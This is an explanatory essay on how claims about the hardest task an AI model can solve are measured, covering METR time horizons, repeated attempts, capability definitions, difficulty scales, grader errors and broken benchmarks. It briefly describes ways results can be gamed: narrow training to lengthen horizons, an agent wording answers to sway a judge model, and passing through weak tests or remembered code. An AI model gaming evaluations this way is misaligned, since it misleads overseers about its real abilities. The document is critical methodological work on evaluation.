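# The hardest task an AI model can solve: how to state the claim and how to check it

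## What the claim leaves unsaid

A capability claim states that an AI model can, or cannot, solve tasks up to some difficulty. A common way to make one is to name the hardest task the model can solve and measure its difficulty in human time, the time a skilled person takes to do it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, described three years of progress this way. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a human programmer 4 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, could complete tasks of 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, tasks of 12 hours. Such claims also matter for safety policy, because many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide what safeguards their models need (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

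The figure of 12 hours is an estimate by METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR expects the model to succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the confidence interval for that figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Someone who hears only that the model "can do 12-hour tasks" will probably assume that it nearly always succeeds. They also can't tell how many attempts the model got, what those attempts cost or what software the model ran on.

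### Model, agent, task, attempt

Most of these claims concern large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the list and calls the function again. The output is text, so the model can edit files or search the web only if someone builds a scaffold around it. A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and calls it in a loop. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of a calculator, which improves a model's performance on arithmetic.

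An agent is a model together with its scaffold. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent tests both at once. A result that a newspaper credits to the model is therefore partly due to the scaffold.

A task is one problem with stated inputs and a stated condition for success. An attempt, or run, is one try by an agent at a task from a fresh start. The grader decides whether the attempt succeeded, and can be a set of tests, a program, another model or a person. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks. In each one, the agent receives a report of a problem in an open-source Python program and has to change the code to fix it. The grader runs the program's tests, and the attempt succeeds only if the tests that were failing now pass and the others still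 do.

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either on one task or as an average over many.

### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

An agent that repairs a fault on Monday may fail to repair the same fault on Tuesday. One reason is that the software usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Attempts can still differ at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how the machine divides up the work and which other requests it handles in the same batch. The tools that the agent calls may also respond differently between attempts.

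Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this matters. They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each combination through all of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst and best of the ten passes, depending on the combination. Results still varied at temperature 0, where one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. The researchers also compared attempts token by token and found that two attempts at the same task diverge early, often within the first few percent of the text. Each attempt then continues from a different history, so a small difference at the start can grow into a different plan for the repair.

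Those are averages over 500 tasks, which even out much of the luck. Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involve several applications, because attempts can diverge at each additional decision. A single attempt is therefore often least informative on hard tasks, which makes it difficult to name the hardest task an agent can solve.

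### An invented agent

The following agent and its results are invented. It makes ten attempts at each of five tasks.

| Human time for the task | Successes in ten attempts | Success rate on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 100% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 90% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 60% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 30% |
| 40 hours | 1 | 10% |

The hardest task this agent can solve depends on how often it must succeed. If one success is enough, the answer is the 40-hour task. If the agent must succeed at least half the time, it is the 4-hour task, and at 80% it is the 1-hour task. If the agent must never fail, it is the 15-minute task, though ten successes in a row are weak evidence that it never fails. The longest of these tasks is 160 times as long as the shortest, yet each answer is a fair reading of the same table. A benchmark report might instead give the average success rate over all fifty attempts,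 58%, which isn't the rate on any of the five tasks.

Real agents show the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues concluded that even models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks cannot reliably do tasks of moderate length.

### What "can" might mean

The claim is unclear partly because "can" has several meanings. It may mean that the agent has solved the task once, or that it usually does. It may also mean that the model would solve the task if given clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time, even if nobody has yet provided them. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best.

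*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, sorts tasks by the model's probability of success within a fixed limit on computation. Tasks with a probability of practically zero are at one end, and tasks at or above a threshold δ, which count as reliably solvable, are at the other. In the band between, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. The 40-hour task in the table is very likely in this middle band, but the band's upper limit depends on δ, which can be any number above 0 and up to 1.

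Philosophers have asked since the early twentieth century what it means for a person to be able to do something. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts one of their answers to AI. In short, a model has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

They lead up to this with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict proves little, because he may have guessed. A wrong verdict in a badly lit room doesn't show that he lacks the skill. Even a long run of correct verdicts is no evidence if he has seen all those vases before and remembers the labels. Similarly, a program that picks every token at random has some tiny chance of printing the solution to any task, but nobody would call it capable. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed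 with another. And a model instructed to answer 57 to everything will be right when asked for 23 plus 34, without having added the numbers.

The full definition starts with a choice of test problems and a rule for what counts as success on them. The model has the capability to do X if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling settings, scaffold), it reliably succeeds at X across the problems whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at X. "Trying" to do X means only that this is the best explanation of the output, and Harding and Sharadin take no view on whether models have real intentions.

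They also propose a test for it. The output should change when the problem changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, but not when only the wording changes from "+" to "plus". The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test, measures how often the model succeeds on the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. Reliable success under one set is enough to establish the capability.

Excluding refusals can change the success rate. Suppose two of the invented agent's four failures on the 4-hour task were refusals to start. Harding and Sharadin's rule would exclude them, raising the success rate from 6 in 10 (60%) to 6 in 8 (75%).

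Harding and Sharadin give no figure for how often a model must succeed to count as doing something "reliably", and say that the threshold depends on the capability. For a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, a single case may be reason for concern. A second gap matters more for claims about the hardest task. Their "reliably" covers a range of problems, whereas the invented table has repeated attempts at one problem for each length. Six successes at one 4-hour task are much weaker evidence about 4-hour tasks in general than about that task.

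"Tried" is even harder to define. Harding and Sharadin admit that in translation any change to the input changes the problem, so their test can't hold the problem constant while varying the input. The test also suits long agent tasks poorly. It requires the same output when only the wording changes, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's output differs between attempts even when the wording is identical. Harding and Sharadin leave the right test for systems that contain language models as parts to future work.

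They also raise a difficult case against their own view. If training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking it. This again raises the question of how high that probability must be.

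A rival account of capability leaves out the idea of trying. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The probability of success rises with the system's ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. METR's time horizon comes from the same tradition. This approach lets an evaluator predict results on tasks that the agent has never attempted, and it would suit the invented agent, whose successes fall steadily as the tasks get longer. But when the success rate falls gradually from 100% to 10%, somebody still has to choose which rate counts as "can".

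For claims about the hardest task, both accounts are more useful for listing what to specify than for settling the answer. Harding and Sharadin also draw a distinction that the rival account omits, between an agent that fails at a task and a model that nobody has yet set to the task properly.

### Four uses of a claim

The right settings depend on what the claim is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) states that the purpose of an evaluation shapes every decision that follows. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

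One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, so the invented agent's single success at 40 hours qualifies. The evaluator may use many attempts, a generous budget and the best available scaffold, as long as the claim mentions them. The grader has to be very accurate, because a false success would leave the claim with no support.

A firm deciding whether to rely on the agent should care little about that success. It needs the success rate on its own kind of task, with the scaffold and budget it will use, and usually on the first attempt. If it hands over work like the 4-hour task, it should expect about four failures in ten. Whether that is tolerable depends on the work and on how easily someone can catch the failures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which takes up Harding and Sharadin's definition, notes that the same evaluation has different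 significance in healthcare than in entertainment recommendations.

Ruling out an ability is harder than establishing one. A single success can establish an ability, but failures show only that the agent failed under the conditions tested. Results depend heavily on which examples testers choose and how they instruct the system, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Testers therefore have to seek the best performance they can get, using better prompts and scaffolds and sometimes further training, and they need to make many attempts. A tester who had made only three of the invented agent's ten attempts at the 40-hour task would have had a 70% chance of seeing no success. Anthropic warns that even when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the reason is usually that the task is broken.

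For tracking progress over time, consistency matters more than the exact level. Tasks that are somewhat too easy are too easy for every model, so the trend may still hold; Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope of their trend more than the figure for any one model. The grader and the required success rate should stay the same from year to year, but it is less clear that the prompt and scaffold should. Harding and Sharadin argue that testing models under identical conditions is not a fair comparison, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise makes the choice depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator who keeps an old scaffold for consistency may underrate the new model, but one who replaces it can no longer credit the whole gain to the model.

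Evaluators have no settled standard for making these decisions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards institute left open for comment until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Whoever makes or judges a claim has to work through the choices one at a time. They first decide how to rank the tasks by difficulty, since "hardest" means nothing without a scale, and then what counts as solved. Next they set the success rate, the number of attempts, the compute, time and money allowed for each attempt, and the scaffold. They then check for contamination, which is the presence of the test's tasks or answers, or close copies of them, in the model's training data or in sources it can look up. Before writing the claim, they also make sure that there are enough tasks and attempts to support the number.

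## Ranking the tasks by difficulty

The invented agent's five tasks are ordered by how long they take a human, which is also the scale METR uses. Experts can instead rate each task or sort the tasks into tiers, a buyer can rank them by the price of the work, and a statistician can infer difficulty from which models fail. These scales can put the same tasks in different orders, so the hardest task on one scale may not be the hardest on another.

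### Human time and the alternatives

Everyone understands how long a task takes a person, and METR had a reason to expect that this time would track difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people longer tend to have more steps. Agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake completes 10 steps in 90% of attempts but 100 steps in only 37%.

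Expert ratings take less work to collect, because nobody has to do the task. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long an engineer who knows the code would need for each repair. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. Tiers like these rank problems but don't show how far apart they are, so a reader can't tell whether a hard problem is slightly harder than a medium one or beyond most programmers. Difficulty can also vary within a tier, so a model that has solved one problem in the top tier may have solved only the easiest one.

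The most expensive job that a model has completed is a poor guide to the hardest, even though price looks more objective because somebody paid it. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of 1,400 freelance programming jobs that together paid over $1 million. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found no significant relation between the price range of these jobs and the success of o1, an OpenAI model. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as other software benchmarks, and it offered no explanation. METR suggests reporting the share of the money that the model earned instead.

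Video length, another scale in the same comparison, fails more visibly as a measure of difficulty. On benchmarks of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under 2 minutes and 67.4% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, accuracy wouldn't fall to 50% until clips were over 1,000 minutes long, so the model could "handle" a video of nearly 17 hours. That number means very little, because a question about a long video isn't much harder than one about a short video. METR therefore uses a rule of thumb: if doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models, length is too weak a predictor to serve as a scale. The invented agent's results pass this test easily, because its odds of failure roughly double with each doubling of human time between 1 hour and 16 hours.

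Item response theory does without any outside measure. Psychologists developed it for exams, where some questions are harder than others and some students are stronger. In its simplest form, each agent has one number for ability and each task has one number for difficulty, and the two determine the probability of success p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An agent solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. To estimate both, a statistician takes a table of which agents solved which tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that make that table most probable. This requires many agents, because with only one agent's results, the statistician can't tell whether the agent is strong or the tasks are easy.

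We can still apply the formula to the invented agent if we set its ability to 0 and treat its success rates as exact. The 1-hour task then has a difficulty of −2.20, the 4-hour task −0.41, the 16-hour task 0.85 and the 40-hour task 2.20. Going from 1 hour to 4 adds 1.8 to the difficulty, while going from 4 hours to 16, also a fourfold step, adds only 1.3. The 15-minute task has no finite difficulty, because the agent never failed it. Tasks that no agent has ever solved also have no finite difficulty, so the method can't rank the hardest tasks against one another.

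The numbers also have no everyday meaning. A reader knows roughly what a 4-hour task is, but not what a difficulty of −0.41 is. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the main alternative to METR's measure, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the resulting scale is harder to interpret.

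### How METR timed the tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST has 97 of them, mostly software work that takes a person between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has 7 research problems in machine learning, all rated at 8 hours. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take from 1 to 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks, which takes 3 seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the 8-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

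The researchers then recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. The professionals knew the field but not the particular project. Their 807 timed attempts took 2,529 hours in total.

An attempt counted only if it reached the task's target score. On the SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts did so, but on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 did. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours and an ordinary average of 3.7. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the human time themselves.

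Finally, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve of each agent's success against human time to find its time horizon. Human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate on these tasks.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If half the people fail and the rest finish in 4 hours, the task is rated at 4 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had left them out because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. It did correct for failure on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer by looking at the screen. People succeeded on 72% of those tasks, so METR divided every human time by 0.72, which lengthens it by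 38%.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects to the timing because METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour, so people who worked slowly earned more. But the bonuses he describes gave them a reason to work quickly. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus at the full rate. On a task with an average of 4 hours, someone who dawdled for an extra hour gained an hour's pay but risked losing a bonus of four hours' pay.

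Witkin's objection to the sample is harder to answer. For each of the longer tasks, METR had about three timings of successful attempts, from people its staff found mainly through their own professional contacts. Three such timings can't establish how long programmers in general would take.

### Tasks too long to time

Long tasks take many hours of human work to time. Suppose METR wants three successful timings of a 100-hour task, half the attempts fail, and the failures last as long as the successes. METR would then need six attempts totaling 600 hours for that one task, which is nearly a quarter of all the hours in the 2025 study.

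METR has relied more on estimates. The tasks behind its original figures mostly took contractors 8 hours or less. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It contained 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR had to build much longer tasks.

In a further METR update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on work that could speed up AI research. They concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable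 Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement tasks than at coding. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The time a person needs for a judgement task is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a model. A person can score an argument quickly, yet models that can write software for hours fall short at it. We therefore can't use a time horizon measured on automatically graded tasks to predict whether a model will succeed at a judgement task that takes a person equally long.

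### Where the scale bends

How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of code changes from METR's own software, and compared contractors with the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

Suppose contractors like these set the times for the invented agent's tasks. A firm whose own engineers need 4 hours for a repair may read the table's 4-hour row and expect the agent to succeed 60% of the time. But the same repair could take the contractors 20 to 72 hours, and the agent succeeds on only 30% of 16-hour tasks and 10% of 40-hour tasks.

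The kind of work can matter even more. METR compared domains using results up to early 2025 and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A 4-hour horizon on software would then correspond to about 2 to 6 minutes on work with a mouse and a screen. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The ratio is also rough because METR had to assume how quickly success on OSWorld falls as tasks get longer.

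Success varies within a single field too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company on their own. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Unless these two kinds of work also differ greatly in length, the kind of work predicted an agent's success better than a doubling of the hours did.

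A task's length can also be hard to separate from the kind of work it involves. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one range of lengths in METR's suite held only 14 tasks, most of them cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems. A developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it heavily on those two subjects, without making it better at long tasks in general.

Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to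 a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

They tested the curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures, although for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly at all for the strongest models.

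Tasks that take a person 5 minutes and tasks that take 25 are about equally hard for AI, so for a model in the flat range, it makes little difference which of these is the longest it has solved. Today's best models are well past that range. But the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's 228 tasks end. If there is another flat stretch among tasks that take a person weeks, a small improvement could extend a model's horizon across all of it.

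### The hardest task solved and the fitted threshold

Even on an agreed scale, "the hardest task it can solve" can refer to two different numbers. One is the maximum, the human time for the longest task the agent has completed. The other is a threshold, the human time at which a curve fitted to all the results crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50%. The invented agent has a maximum of 40 hours, but its 50% threshold lies somewhere between 4 and 16 hours, at a length it never attempted.

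Real models show the same gap. OpenAI's o3 had a threshold of 110 minutes in the 2025 study but completed several tasks of over 4 hours. METR put the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that model's results on 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only 4 reliably.

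The maximum tends to rise with the number of tasks that testers try. Suppose an agent has an independent 5% chance of solving each of 20 very long tasks. The chance that it fails them all is 0.95^20, or 36%, so it has a 64% chance of solving at least one. That chance would be 23% with 5 such tasks and 95% with 60, though the agent's ability is the same. Extra tasks raise the chance less if they all depend on the same missing skill, because the agent will tend to fail them together. For a threshold, more tasks mainly improve precision and don't push the result upwards, because failures count too.

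Errors in the human times inflate the maximum too. If one of the 20 tasks is estimated at 40 hours but takes 5, it is probably the one the agent solves. Picking the longest success therefore favours tasks with overestimated times, and most of METR's long tasks have only estimated times.

At any given task length, there are many tasks that a model nearly always solves and many that it almost never solves, so a 50% horizon of 4 hours doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 4-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each model's repeated attempts at the same task and found that in 83% of cases the attempts all succeeded or all failed. The share would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates on the fitted curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR doesn't allow for this spread in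 difficulty, and that its horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long as a result.

The maximum is suitable for claiming that something is possible, if the claim also gives the number of tasks tried. The threshold is more useful to a firm deciding whether to rely on an agent.

### Whether one scale is enough

All of this assumes that tasks have a single order of difficulty. If one model is better at long repairs and another is better at using a mouse, which task is harder depends on the model. The assumption holds fairly well within software, where Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between one model's successes across tasks and another's. METR's comparison of domains gives much less reason to think it holds across all kinds of work.

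Witkin objects that even METR's software tasks are too unlike real work. For example, they are graded automatically, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues had scored their tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as scarce resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier tasks.

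METR's general answer to its critics is that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), stands by the core results but says that many people overstate the measurements' precision. The arithmetic partly supports him. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the time that horizons take to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that changes in how to treat the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while an error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

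The defence fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators, who estimated times for engineers familiar with the code, underestimated the easy tasks more than the hard ones. That would exaggerate the gap in length between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster. When METR changed to a set of 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. Doubling times vary even more across domains, from about 3 months in competition mathematics to about 20 months in self-driving cars.

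METR's reply works for trends within one kind of task, if the task times are estimated consistently. It doesn't support a claim about the hardest task a model can solve, because that claim is about an absolute level rather than a trend. When METR changed its task suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same.

Results from inside AI companies suggest that the level can be much further off than that. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate the length of real tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend to current models gives figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the companies' estimates assume the speed of their own staff, the gap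 between contractors and maintainers could explain a factor of 5 to 18, but not all of the difference. Someone who reads that a model can do 12-hour tasks needs to know what kind of work the tasks involved and whose speed the 12 hours are based on.

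## Deciding what counts as solved

Whichever scale ranks the tasks, the hardest one an agent has solved depends on which attempts the grader accepts. A grader can give a false pass, by accepting a wrong solution, or a false fail, by rejecting a right one. Suppose an agent truly solves a task in a share s of its attempts, while the grader accepts a share a of wrong solutions and rejects a share r of right ones. Then:

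measured success rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

On easy tasks s is close to 1, so false fails matter most. On a task far beyond the agent, s is 0 and the measured rate equals a. If a is 5% and the grader's mistakes are independent, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success. If the grader checks for something that isn't in the task description, r may be close to 100%, and false fails will make even a perfect agent seem unable to do the task.

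### Four kinds of grader

Most coding benchmarks use hidden tests, which run the agent's program and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests give false passes when they check too little. For example, ReLU, a function common in machine learning, returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 would pass any test that used only negative inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that incomplete tests overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips. Hidden tests give false fails when they require details, such as a class name, that the agent could not have known.

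Other benchmarks compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer. This works badly when a right answer can take several forms. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope. The model answered P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave the model zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more extreme case from SARA, a set of legal questions with numerical answers. Repairing the scoring program raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model, without any change to the answers.

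How often correct answers are marked wrong depends on the kind of answer. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to re-check answers that benchmarks of questions about images had marked wrong. The model accepted 28 to 48% of these answers on ST-VQA, but at most 4% on a benchmark about charts.

Answer matching can also produce false passes. If the grader only checks that the right answer appears somewhere in the text, an agent can pass by listing every possibility. An agent may also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For example, if a tax rule turns every negative result into zero, an answer of zero can hide earlier mistakes.

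A language model acting as judge can recognise that two expressions are equal. In the physics audit, 40 of 56 apparent errors on PHYBench, which scores answers by fixed rules, were grading mistakes, compared with only 3 of 22 on UGPhysics, whose grader includes a judge model. Those audits covered only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt, so they can't show how often it accepted wrong answers. Judges are more accurate in some subjects than in others, and an agent may be able to word its answer to influence the verdict. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring how well a judge agrees with people, and how consistent its own verdicts are, before relying on it.

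People can assess things that no test covers, such as whether code is readable. But they are slow and expensive, they miss bugs, and they disagree with one another.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Two graders can give very different results even when both work as intended. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 tasks. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They said whether they would accept each change and, if not, whether the main problem was that it failed to fix the fault, broke other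 code or was badly written.

To measure how consistent the maintainers' reviews were, METR also gave them 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. An agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. It also calculated time horizons from both sets of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers. This gap is large enough to matter, even though the horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

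The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent submitted its work once, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems. The reviews also weren't fully realistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes.

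A firm that would have to maintain the code should count a task as solved only if its own reviewers would accept the work. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can find and repair a fault can reasonably ignore complaints about style, but not cases where the change failed to fix the fault or broke something else. A claim based on SWE-bench should say that the agent's changes pass the tests, which is weaker than saying that the agent resolves the problems.

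### Where to put the pass mark

Many graders produce a score, and somebody has to decide what score counts as a success. In METR's trading-strategy task, the target is to make the program 30 times faster, so an agent that makes it 25 times faster fails, though it would succeed if the target were 20.

METR's maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. With a pass mark of 80%, about 85% of the human changes passed, compared with the 68% that the maintainers accepted outright. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore explains some of the maintainers' inconsistency, but not most of the gap between their judgements and the test results.

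Suppose the grader for the invented agent's 16-hour task runs 20 hidden tests, and the ten attempts pass 20, 20, 20, 19, 18, 15, 12, 9, 4 and 0 of them.

| Tests an attempt must pass | Successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 3 |
| At least 18 | 5 |
| At least 12 | 7 |

The earlier figure of 3 in 10 counts only attempts that pass all 20 tests. If 18 are enough, the agent succeeds half the time, and the hardest task it can solve at a 50% success rate becomes the 16-hour task instead of the 4-hour one. A developer could also report the average share of tests passed, which is 68.5%, although only 30% of the attempts passed them all.

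Whether 18 is a reasonable pass mark depends on what the other two tests check. A program that fails them may still be useful if it only formats a date wrongly, but not if it deletes customer records. The evaluator should set the mark before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify whichever mark gives the preferred answer.

### Broken benchmarks

Faulty grading is common even in benchmarks that AI companies use to compare their models. Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of them, the grade could differ from what the agent had achieved. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it.

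The clearest example is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

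Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find false passes. To find false fails, Zhu and colleagues suggest building an automatic solver known to be correct and checking that it passes.

SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, passes some wrong solutions and fails some correct ones. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding faults in its easier predecessor, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews found 249 broken.

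Some of the tasks had tests that demanded unstated details, or descriptions that left out requirements or misled the agent. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of tasks that are unsolvable as written at 15 to 24%.

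The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the missing details or remembered the original code. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of sound tasks that the model solves.

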